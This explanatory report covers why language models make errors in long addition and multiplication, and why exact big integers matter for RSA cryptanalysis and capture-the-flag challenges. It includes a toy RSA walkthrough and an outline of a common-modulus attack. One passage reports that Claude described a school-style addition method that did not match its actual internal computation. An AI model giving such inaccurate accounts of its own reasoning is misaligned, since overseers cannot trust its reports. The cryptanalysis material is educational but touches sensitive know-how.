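# Exact big-integer arithmetic in language models and the use of computer algebra tools for cryptanalysis

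## Why attacks on ciphers need exact integers

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of matching keys to encrypt and sign messages. The owner publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps the other secret for decrypting. Cryptanalysis is the study of breaking such methods, usually by working out the secret key or the message from public information. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes and still very common, encrypting a message and breaking the encryption both consist of arithmetic on whole numbers hundreds of digits long.

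Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good deal of a cryptanalyst's work. They can recall published attacks, read a cipher's source code and write programs that exploit its flaws. They have more trouble with long arithmetic written out as text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier on *AICrypto*, a set of cryptography problems, write that language models are not good at large-number calculation. They let the models run programs for the practical problems.

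### A toy RSA key

RSA is named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who gave the full description in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* in February 1978. A multiple-choice question by Wang and colleagues uses an RSA key small enough to work through on paper, with primes p = 11 and q = 17 and public exponent e = 7. The ciphertext (the encrypted message) is 44, which decrypts to 22.

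RSA does its arithmetic with remainders. The product of the two primes, n = 11 × 17 = 187, is the modulus, so RSA divides each result by 187 and keeps only the remainder. For example, 200 becomes 13, just as 15 o'clock is 3 on a twelve-hour clock. This is written 200 mod 187 = 13.

To encrypt a message, the sender first converts it to a number below n. Rivest and colleagues numbered the letters from A as 01 to Z as 26, so V is 22. The sender then raises this number to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, an operation called modular exponentiation. With e = 7 and n = 187, 22^7 = 2,494,357,888, and dividing that by 187 gives 13,338,812 with remainder 44.

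Recovering 22 from 44 takes a second, secret exponent, d. It exists because the remainders of successive powers repeat in a cycle. The successive powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1 when divided by 11, and then the list repeats. The tenth power of any number not divisible by 11 leaves 1 on division by 11, and the sixteenth power of any number not divisible by 17 leaves 1 on division by 17. Since 160 = 10 × 16 is a multiple of both 10 and 16, the 160th power of a number divisible by neither prime leaves 1 on division by either, and the 161st power gives back the original number. The message 22 is a multiple of 11, so its powers all leave 0 on division by 11 and that remainder is also unchanged. Rivest and colleagues cover this case in their proof.

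The owner of the key therefore needs a d for which e × d is one more than a multiple of 160. Since 7 × 23 = 161, d = 23 works. The number 23 is called the modular inverse of 7 modulo 160, because 7 × 23 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 160. Raising the message to the 7th power and then to the 23rd is the same as raising it to the 161st, which gives back the original message. A short procedure based on Euclid's algorithm finds the inverse quickly, even for the large numbers used in practice.

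Anyone may know 187 and 7, but the key is secure only while 160 stays secret. That number is (p − 1) × (q − 1), and the obvious way to calculate it is from p and q. Finding the primes whose product is a given number is called factoring. A few trial divisions factor 187, and one more step gives d. No known method can do the same for a well-made key of practical size in a reasonable time.

Rivest and colleagues showed that finding 160 by another route would be no easier than factoring n, because anyone who knows 160 can easily compute the primes. Their sum, p + q, equals n − 160 + 1, or 187 − 160 + 1 = 28. Squaring 28 and subtracting 4 × 187 leaves 36, whose square root, 6, is the difference between the primes. The two numbers with sum 28 and difference 6 are 17 and 11. If the attacker had 159 instead, the sum would come out as 29 and the number under the root as 93. Since 93 is not a square,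 an error of one in the input leaves the attacker with no whole-number candidates for the primes.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman could not prove that every way of breaking RSA is as hard as factoring n, and the question is still open. In practice, many attacks avoid factoring by exploiting a mistake in how someone made or used the key. In the toy example, 44 and 187 are both multiples of 11, so calculating their greatest common divisor reveals p. With primes of real size, a random message would share a factor with n less than once in 10^300 tries.

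### Six hundred correct digits

RSA keys in use today typically have a modulus of at least 2,048 bits (binary digits), and a 2,048-bit modulus has 617 decimal digits. The parts of the toy key correspond to those of a real key as follows.

| Part | Toy key | 2048-bit key | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus n | 187 | 617 digits | everyone |
| Public exponent e | 7 | usually 65,537 | everyone |
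| Primes p and q | 11 and 17 | about 308 digits each | the owner |
| Secret exponent d | 23 | up to 617 digits | the owner |

In 1978 Rivest and colleagues recommended a modulus of about 200 digits. A team in Germany factored a 200-digit RSA number in 2005, and keys have grown longer since. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

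A processor with 64-bit words handles whole numbers of up to about 20 digits in a single step. Anything longer is a big integer, which software has to split into pieces, calculating with each and carrying between them. Good libraries that do this and return every digit correctly have existed for decades. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest, which is accurate enough for most scientific work.

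Decryption needs every digit of the ciphertext to be right, whereas in most of science a small error does little harm. An engineer who knows the load on a beam to four digits can build the bridge. If the first 600 digits of a 617-digit number are right and the last 17 are wrong, the relative error is below one part in 10^599, far smaller than in any physical measurement. A ciphertext with that error is still useless for decryption. With the toy key, d = 23, the ciphertext 44 decrypts to 22. Its neighbours 43 and 45 decrypt to 87 and 122, which have no visible relation to 22 or to each other and are not letters in the 1978 numbering. Each multiplication enlarges an error, and each division by the modulus brings the result back into the range from 0 to 186, so after a few rounds the size of the original error no longer matters.

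Factoring also requires the exact integer. Consecutive whole numbers never share a factor greater than 1. For example, 187 has no such factor in common with 186 = 2 × 3 × 31 or 188 = 2 × 2 × 47. An attacker who factors a modulus with a wrong final digit learns nothing about the key.

The one exception is that incomplete numbers can be useful when the attacker knows which digits are right. Cryptographers have published methods for rebuilding a whole prime or secret exponent from a large enough known part of it. An unmarked error somewhere in 617 digits is different, because the attacker does not know which digits to keep.

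A proposed answer is much easier to check than to find. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), posted in September 2026, gives the two primes of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis factored with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The search took about 30 years of graphics-processor time, spread over ten days and as many as 2,048 processors. Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second. The last three digits can be checked by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which matches the challenge number's final digits, 391. A wrong pair could pass this three-digit test by luck, but not the full multiplication.

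A recovered message is equally easy to test, since anyone can encrypt it again with the public key and see whether the result matches the ciphertext. An attacker can therefore use a language model whose proposals are often wrong, as long as an exact check rejects the failures. But a model that multiplies in text can get the check wrong too. When a check fails, the attacker can't tell from the failure alone whether the attack was a bad choice or the arithmetic contained an error.

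### What a challenge looks like

Most of the evidence on how models handle such work comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security competition puzzles in which the solver has to recover a hidden string, the flag. In a typical cryptographic challenge, the organisers provide the source code of a flawed encryption program and the output from one run. The solver finds the flaw in the code and uses it to recover the flag from the output.

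Wang and colleagues show an example from BlueHens CTF 2023. A short Python script, main.py, multiplies two 512-bit primes to get n, then encrypts the same message twice, once with the exponent 71 and once with 101. The public copy of the script has a placeholder instead of the real flag. A second file, output.txt, lists the two exponents, along with n and the two ciphertexts, which have just over 300 digits each. The flaw is that both encryptions use the same modulus. Because 71 and 101 have no common factor, the solver can recover the message by multiplying suitable powers of the two ciphertexts modulo n, without factoring n. The solver then converts the resulting number into text, which is the flag if every step was exact.

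The benchmark contains 150 challenges of this general kind, taken from established competitions. Of these, 137 date from 2023 or later, so that the models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. An attempt counts only if the model finds the correct flag within 100 actions.

### Models, interpreters and four programs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which in numbers are one to three digits long. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Writing a 617-digit number therefore takes at least 206 steps, and the model can't change earlier tokens, only add a correction later.

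A code interpreter lets a model run programs it has written and read their output. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a program, and an ordinary processor does the arithmetic. For this, models most often use Python, which has built-in integers of unlimited length. A model that repeatedly writes commands, runs them and reads the results is acting as an agent. Wang and colleagues had their models attempt the CTF challenges this way.

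Four more specialised programs come up again and again in this kind of work:

- SageMath is a free computer algebra system, with a language based on Python, that calculates exactly with integers, polynomials and other algebraic objects.
- Microsoft Research's *Z3*, usually typed z3, searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or for a proof that there are none.
- RsaCtfTool takes an RSA key and tries a long list of known attacks on it, one after another.
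- yafu chooses and combines factoring methods automatically, and works best on general numbers of up to 160 digits, as its developer bbuhrow notes in *YAFU*.

These programs don't make the carrying errors that people and language models make, but they do only what their input specifies. In the BlueHens challenge, somebody still has to notice that the script encrypts one message twice, remember that this is a known mistake, copy three 300-digit numbers into a program without error, write the right calculation and recognise the flag in the output. If a digit of n is wrong, the program gives an exact answer to the wrong problem.

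## Tokens, digit alignment and addition errors

To add two long numbers on paper, a person writes one under the other with the units lined up, then works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. A language model reads both numbers as one row of tokens, without aligned columns, and writes the sum from the left, where a digit can depend on carries from digits to its right. These two differences cause most of the addition errors that researchers can explain, in which the model either lines the numbers up wrongly or gets a carry wrong.

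### How tokenizers cut numbers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a large sample of text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that this treats numbers haphazardly, so 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

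Developers have since adopted fixed rules for splitting numbers. PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen give every digit its own token, while OpenAI's recent open models and newer versions of Llama have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The three-digit tokenizers usually group digits in threes from the left, leaving any remaining one or two digits at the end. This splits the sum 1234567 + 89012 = 1323579 as follows.

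| Number | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123 (× 10,000) | 456 (× 10) | 7 (× 1) |
| 89012 | 890 (× 100) | 12 (× 1) | none |
| 1323579 | 132 (× 10,000) | 357 (× 10) | 9 (× 1) |

The first tokens of the two inputs, 123 and 890, are multiplied by different powers of ten, and so are 456 and 12. To write 132, the model has to add the 8 from 890 to 123, then work out that the remaining digits, 4567 and 9012, add up to more than 10,000 and produce a carry. Shifting one row of tokens doesn't align the numbers, because the token boundaries fall at different decimal places. Under this rule, two numbers line up only if their lengths leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The lengths here, 7 and 5, leave remainders of 1 and 2.

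The same misalignment occurs in RSA. Computing (p − 1) × (q − 1) for a 2048-bit key involves subtracting p + q, which has 309 digits, from the 617-digit modulus. When digits are grouped in threes from the left, the last token of p + q has three digits and the last token of the modulus has two, so no token boundaries line up by place value.

With single-digit tokens, the model still has to match digits by place value, but shifting one number by whole tokens always aligns them. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, also works. It splits 1234567 and 89012 into 1|234|567 and 89|012, and the tokens can then be added in columns. The sums are 567 + 012 = 579 and 234 + 89 = 323, and the leading 1 is unchanged, so the result is 1|323|579.

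The tokenizer of Arcee's 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large applies this rule. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version took minutes to process single documents with very long strings of digits, so the tokenizer now splits each string into pieces of at most 510 digits before grouping. A 617-digit modulus exceeds this limit. If the first piece holds the leading 510 digits, the remaining 107 start with a group of two, and the 170 groups before them no longer line up with the thousands.

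Even when digits are grouped correctly, the model must still work out each group's place value. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) notes that the token 123 can stand for 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000, depending on how many groups follow it. In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) encountered a related problem when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1, which groups digits from the left. The calculator had to extract the digits from the model's internal activity. Numbering its digit slots from the units upward caused significant problems, which went away when they numbered the slots from the leading digit instead.

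### GPT-3.5 and the fourth digit

Singh and Strouse measured how much the direction of digit grouping affects addition accuracy. They gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 90 random addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight solved examples. It got 75.6% right. Adding commas every three digits from the right, which forces the tokenizer to split the numbers there, raised its accuracy to 97.8%. The same change raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.4% to 98.9%.

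Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the gain does not depend on commas being the usual way to write numbers. Extra tokens might also help by giving the model more steps in which to calculate, but this does not explain the gain, because separators every three digits from the left brought no such improvement.

The direction of grouping hardly mattered when the sum had as many digits as one of the inputs, but accuracy without commas fell to 8.25% when a final carry made the sum longer than both inputs. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the tokenizer splits the inputs as 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 but the sum as 118|315|36, so each token of the answer covers different columns from the input tokens. Apart from a couple of malformed replies, every wrong answer to these problems had the first three digits right and the fourth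 wrong.

The number of carries in a problem made no visible difference to accuracy. With commas, GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of 1,300 sums. In 24 of these, the last digit of a token, the one that depends on a carry from the next token, was off by one.

GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when it regrouped the digits itself by repeating the problem with commas before answering. Adding commas only to the answer helped less. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model.

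In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B different tokens for the same digits, without adding separators or retraining the model. Grouping the input digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers.

### Ten thousand sums

These tests stop at ten digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, covers addition of numbers from 1 to 100 digits long. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length, or 10,000 problems per model, and asked for only the sum. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, along with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and did much better. They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the correct sum.

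Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

Bie and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers, counting one as a misalignment error if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. For 555555 + 123456 the right answer is 679011. Shifting the first number one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that starts with 567900 counts as misaligned. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

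The test for close carry errors uses the first wrong digit from the left. If that digit is one too high and the column to its right sums to 9, the model has carried when it should not have. If it is one too low and that column sums to 10, the model has missed a carry. The column sum includes any incoming carry. In 11 + 19 = 30, for example, an answer in the twenties is a close carry error because the units sum to exactly 10.

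| Model | Digits per token | Errors of these two types | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | varies, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 digit |

Most of Claude's errors were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. A close carry error usually leaves only a few digits wrong, but a misalignment can make every digit after it wrong. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither of these two main types. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and occasionally ran to thousands of digits.

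The last column of the table is the best evidence that tokens have something to do with misalignment. Apart from GPT-5, the models usually slip by exactly one full token, whether that token holds one digit or three. (Anthropic and Google had not published the tokenizers of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so Bie and colleagues inferred them from the number of tokens that each company's counting service reports.)

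GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that the digits divided evenly into three-digit tokens. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three, while those of models that tokenize each digit separately did not.

This can't be quite the same effect that Singh and Strouse found. Both inputs here have the same length, so the tokenizer cuts them in the same places. About 60% of such sums are one digit longer than the inputs, whether the inputs have 60 digits or 61, so a longer answer shifts the groups about equally often at every length. The short token at the end of each input does change with a period of three, and Bie and colleagues suspect that mixing tokens of different lengths makes misalignment worse.

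Their overall evidence on tokenization is mixed, though. The models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors, although their tokens never vary in length. Longer tokens may help because there are fewer to align, since a 99-digit number takes 33 three-digit tokens instead of 99 single-digit ones. But the models also differ in size, training data and many other ways, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these differences from those of tokenization.

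### Carries near the threshold

Two random digits plus any incoming carry add up to 9 or 10 (a close carry) about one time in five. Bie and colleagues propose a simple account in which the model errs only at close carries, each time with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. The probability that it gets a sum with n close carries right is then (1 − p)^n.

The formula was tested on problems with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. For each model, p was chosen to match the observed error rate. The formula's predictions of how many close carries a model would get through before its first error were often close to the results, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the units.

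The formula shows why even a small error rate makes many sums wrong at cryptographic lengths. If p is 1%, a model gets 86% of sums with 15 close carries right. Adding two 617-digit numbers produces about 120 close carries, and the model gets only 30% of those sums right. To get 99% of them right, it would have to make no more than one error in about 12,000 close carries.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why errors are concentrated around 9 and 10. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they defined a carry potential: the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on to the units. The true carry is the whole-number part of this potential. If the next two columns add up to 9 and 4, the potential is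 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94 and the carry is 0.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds only a noisy estimate of this potential and then rounds it down. If the estimate is 0.07 too high, 0.94 becomes 1.01 and the model carries a 1 by mistake. The same error at 0.44 is harmless, because 0.51 still rounds down to 0. The observed errors fit this explanation, since many occurred where the potential is near a whole number and few occurred in between. Using small classifiers, Wen and colleagues could also recover the column sum and the potential from the model's internal activity. Checking one against the other let them correct many errors as the model was writing, which suggests that the model often had the information it needed when it chose the wrong digit.

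*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on sums generally fell as the numbers got longer. Among numbers of the same length, however, it didn't fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grew, which suggests that carries aren't the whole difficulty.

The same paper tests whether writing the sum from the units digit upward reduces errors, since each carry then comes before the digit that needs it. Earlier research found that models learn addition more easily in this order, but it does not help a model that has already learned ordinary notation. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions from examples, reversing the answer lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 22.7%. After a later stage of training, it lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 43.8%.

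### What the output tokens train

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that tokenization matters more for how a model has to write numbers than for how it reads them. Nearly all of this research focuses on reading. In ordinary training, the loss measures how wrong the model's prediction of each token was, so the size of a token decides how much the model has to get right in one step.

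To answer 347 + 231 = 578, a model with single-digit tokens writes 5, 7 and 8 in three steps. Each digit has its own loss, so if the last digit is wrong, training corrects that digit. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step. If it writes 579, that counts as a wrong token like any other, with no credit for the correct 5 and 7. Random guessing succeeds one time in 1,000 either way, but the two models get different feedback, so their learning problems differ.

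Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition, varying the input and output tokens independently to separate their effects. They wrote numbers with the units digit first, so that no digit depended on a later one. Models that output one digit per token learned quickly and reliably, unlike those that output whole numbers as single tokens, regardless of how the inputs were tokenized. The final accuracies of the five best runs in each group fit this pattern less clearly.

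| | Writes single digits | Writes whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Here the two mixed designs perform almost equally, and models that write whole numbers improve from 85.3% to 98.9% when they read single digits. The case for the output side therefore rests more on how quickly and reliably the models learned than on how well the best ones performed.

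The output tokens also affected what the models computed internally. At the equals sign, just before the answer, a simple classifier could read all three digits of the result from the models that wrote whole numbers, but only the next digit from the models that wrote single digits. When Baeumel and colleagues switched the single-digit models to the usual order, with the hundreds first, the later digits became partly readable, since the first digit can depend on a carry from them. But the loss at that step depends only on the first digit, so the model has to learn the carry as a by-product. Baeumel and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this may be one reason why tasks that require looking ahead are fragile.

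Larger models provide related evidence. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that models such as Llama 3, which write up to three digits at once, still process the hundreds, tens and units along separate internal pathways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in a test of six-digit addition, a model with three-digit tokens learned to represent numbers by their remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, while a model with six-digit tokens learned no such pattern. In both cases the input and output tokens change together, so neither result shows which of the two is responsible.

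Zheng and colleagues nearly doubled Llama's accuracy by regrouping only the input, without changing its training. This shows that how the input is grouped still matters a great deal in a trained model. The result is harder to reconcile with the work of Baeumel and colleagues, but doesn't refute their claim, which is about how models learn.

If they are right, an arithmetic test that compares Gemini with GPT-5 compares models that trained on different tasks, and a gap between them needn't reflect a difference in ability. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found only 11 that mentioned how the models tokenize numbers. Another 83 compared single-digit with multi-digit models without saying so. How much this distorts the results is unknown, because the experiments cover only three-digit sums in very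 small models, and later training that rewards whole solutions may weaken the effect.

### Addition in late 2026

The models that Bie and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at adding. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave current models 20 sums at each of five lengths, with reasoning set to high and up to 32,768 tokens per reply. These are the numbers of exact answers out of 20.

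| Model | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in a 2048-bit RSA key fall between the last two columns. Some of the progress since 2025 probably comes from letting models reason before they answer, because Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer. Twenty problems are too few to reveal small error rates. A model that got one sum in eight wrong would have about a 7% chance of getting all 20 right.

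Most of the failures of Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1,000 digits were replies that ran out of tokens, which a user would notice. The seven errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were finished answers that looked just like correct ones but differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. Mohsenvand did not sort these errors by type, but a close carry error would usually leave a single wrong digit, while hundreds of wrong digits suggest that the model lost track of its position in the numbers.

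Neural networks can add exactly, so these errors are not inherent to the technology. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, which tokenize numbers one digit at a time. In all ten sessions, the models got all 100 sums right at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent itself had been able to run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material produced a model that became less accurate as the numbers grew.

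Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, prevents misalignment by using an ordinary program to arrange the numbers in columns. The program shows a small vision-language model one column at a time, with two digits and any carry. Since either digit position may be blank, there are 242 possible views. Mohsenvand tested the model on all of them, using the laptop that runs it, and proved that a model that passes every test adds numbers of any length correctly, provided the program presents the columns properly.

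The proof depends on the model receiving only the current column as input. Mohsenvand proved that if a model also reads its own earlier steps, as ordinary language models do when they reason in text, passing a finite set of tests cannot guarantee correct answers on longer inputs. Sketchpad trades speed for its guarantee, taking about a tenth of a second per column. Adding two 617-digit numbers would take it roughly a minute, while Python needs far less than a thousandth of a second.

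## Approximate calculation and multiplication

The best recent models add most pairs of 1,000-digit numbers correctly, but multiplication is much harder for them. A model that answers without writing out any steps tends to get the size of a product about right, and often the last digit, but gets digits in between wrong. Studies of how models calculate internally partly explain this.

### Rough size and last digit

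In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, the researchers traced two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like an entry in an addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate within 4 of 95 would lead to the same correct answer.

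The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which did not match the process they had traced. Models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but they learn to do arithmetic through a separate process, so a model's description of a calculation is weak evidence that it performed that calculation.

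The table entry for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

An approximate size and a last digit are enough to determine a two-digit answer, but in a long number they would determine only the digits at the two ends.

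### A bag of heuristics

A year earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described a similar mechanism at the level of single neurons. They studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder or contains a certain pattern of digits. No single rule is enough to find 158, but their small contributions together give it the highest score.

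To find the neurons that matter, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers, and 91% of these followed an identifiable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while the other rules still supported the right answer.

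On average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, but their total support for the correct number was slightly lower. A shortage of rules therefore doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

All the numbers in this study fit in a single token, which in Llama 3 8B means they were no larger than 1,000. The rules therefore pick one answer from a list of about a thousand. No model could hold such a list for 300-digit numbers. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently.

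Later work supports the basic finding for small numbers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons took part in all three. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, copying the activity of these shared neurons from the success to the failure corrected more than 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions. In these cases, the model already had the neurons it needed, but the wording of the problem had not activated them correctly.

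Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more orderly mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a kind of spiral. Distance along the axis corresponds to a number's size, and the angle around it to the number's place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. The models add by turning the helix, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward 6 hours from 9 brings it to 3. This needn't contradict the bag of heuristics, since a neuron responding to the angle would look like a last-digit rule, and one responding to the distance would look like a range rule.

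In Wen and colleagues' account of noisy carries, by contrast, the sum within a column is generally right and only the carry is approximate. How these findings fit together is still unclear. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts the evidence for heuristics with the evidence for separate digit-by-digit pathways and treats the question as open.

### The middle columns

In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other, and each product belongs to a column. The columns for 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652 are as follows.

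| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

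The last digit depends on one digit product. The thousands digit depends on four, plus a carry from the six products to the right. The leading digit depends on all sixteen, but a rough estimate of the size is usually enough to find it. It is not enough for this product, since rounding the factors to 1,230 and 5,680 gives 6,986,400, which is within 0.3% of the right answer but starts with the wrong digit. A rough estimate is not precise enough to help with the middle digits, and they depend on too many digit products for a small table of last digits to cover.

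Multiplication gets harder as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 617-digit numbers produces 617 digit products in the fullest column, which add up to about 12,500 on average. The carry into that column is around 1,400, whereas the carry when adding two numbers is never more than 1.

### Training on four-digit products

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models fail to learn these middle digits. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Bai and colleagues trained very small ones, with two layers, on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the units digit written first.

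The model trained only on problems and answers got about 1% of the products right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once and the hundreds later, but it never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. A 12-layer model did no better, although Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%.

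The researchers attribute the model's failure on the middle digits to how training works. Training changes a model in small steps, each of which should make its predictions slightly better. Once the outer digits were right, the model could improve only by getting the middle ones right, which required combining many digit products at once. No small change achieved this, so the model stopped improving.

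A second model of the same size learned from examples that at first included the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 + 360, followed by the running total of 408. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The finished model got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collected the results needed for the current column.

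Bai and colleagues then tested their explanation on a third model. This model never saw any working, but it was also trained to predict each column's total including the carry, which is 66 for the thousands column above. It reached 99% accuracy, so two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training fails to find the solution. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the additional training target is specific to multiplication and would not help with other tasks.

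They describe the problem as long-range dependency, because each middle digit depends on many digits elsewhere in the text. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the dependency comes from writing the numbers in a row. Wei arranged binary numbers in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of two to six bits and then multiplied random numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed to repeat it on larger grids.

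Wei's encoding fills the grid with all the digit products before the network starts, so the network only has to sort and add them. Still, the result shows that a learned procedure can multiply numbers of cryptographic size exactly if it keeps repeating one small, reliable step, which a language model answering in a single pass can't do.

### Wrong by about one per cent

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked at what wrong answers to multiplication problems have in common. They gave five small open models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. The models had no tools and could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps.

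Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. For RSA, however, a close answer is no more useful than a random number.

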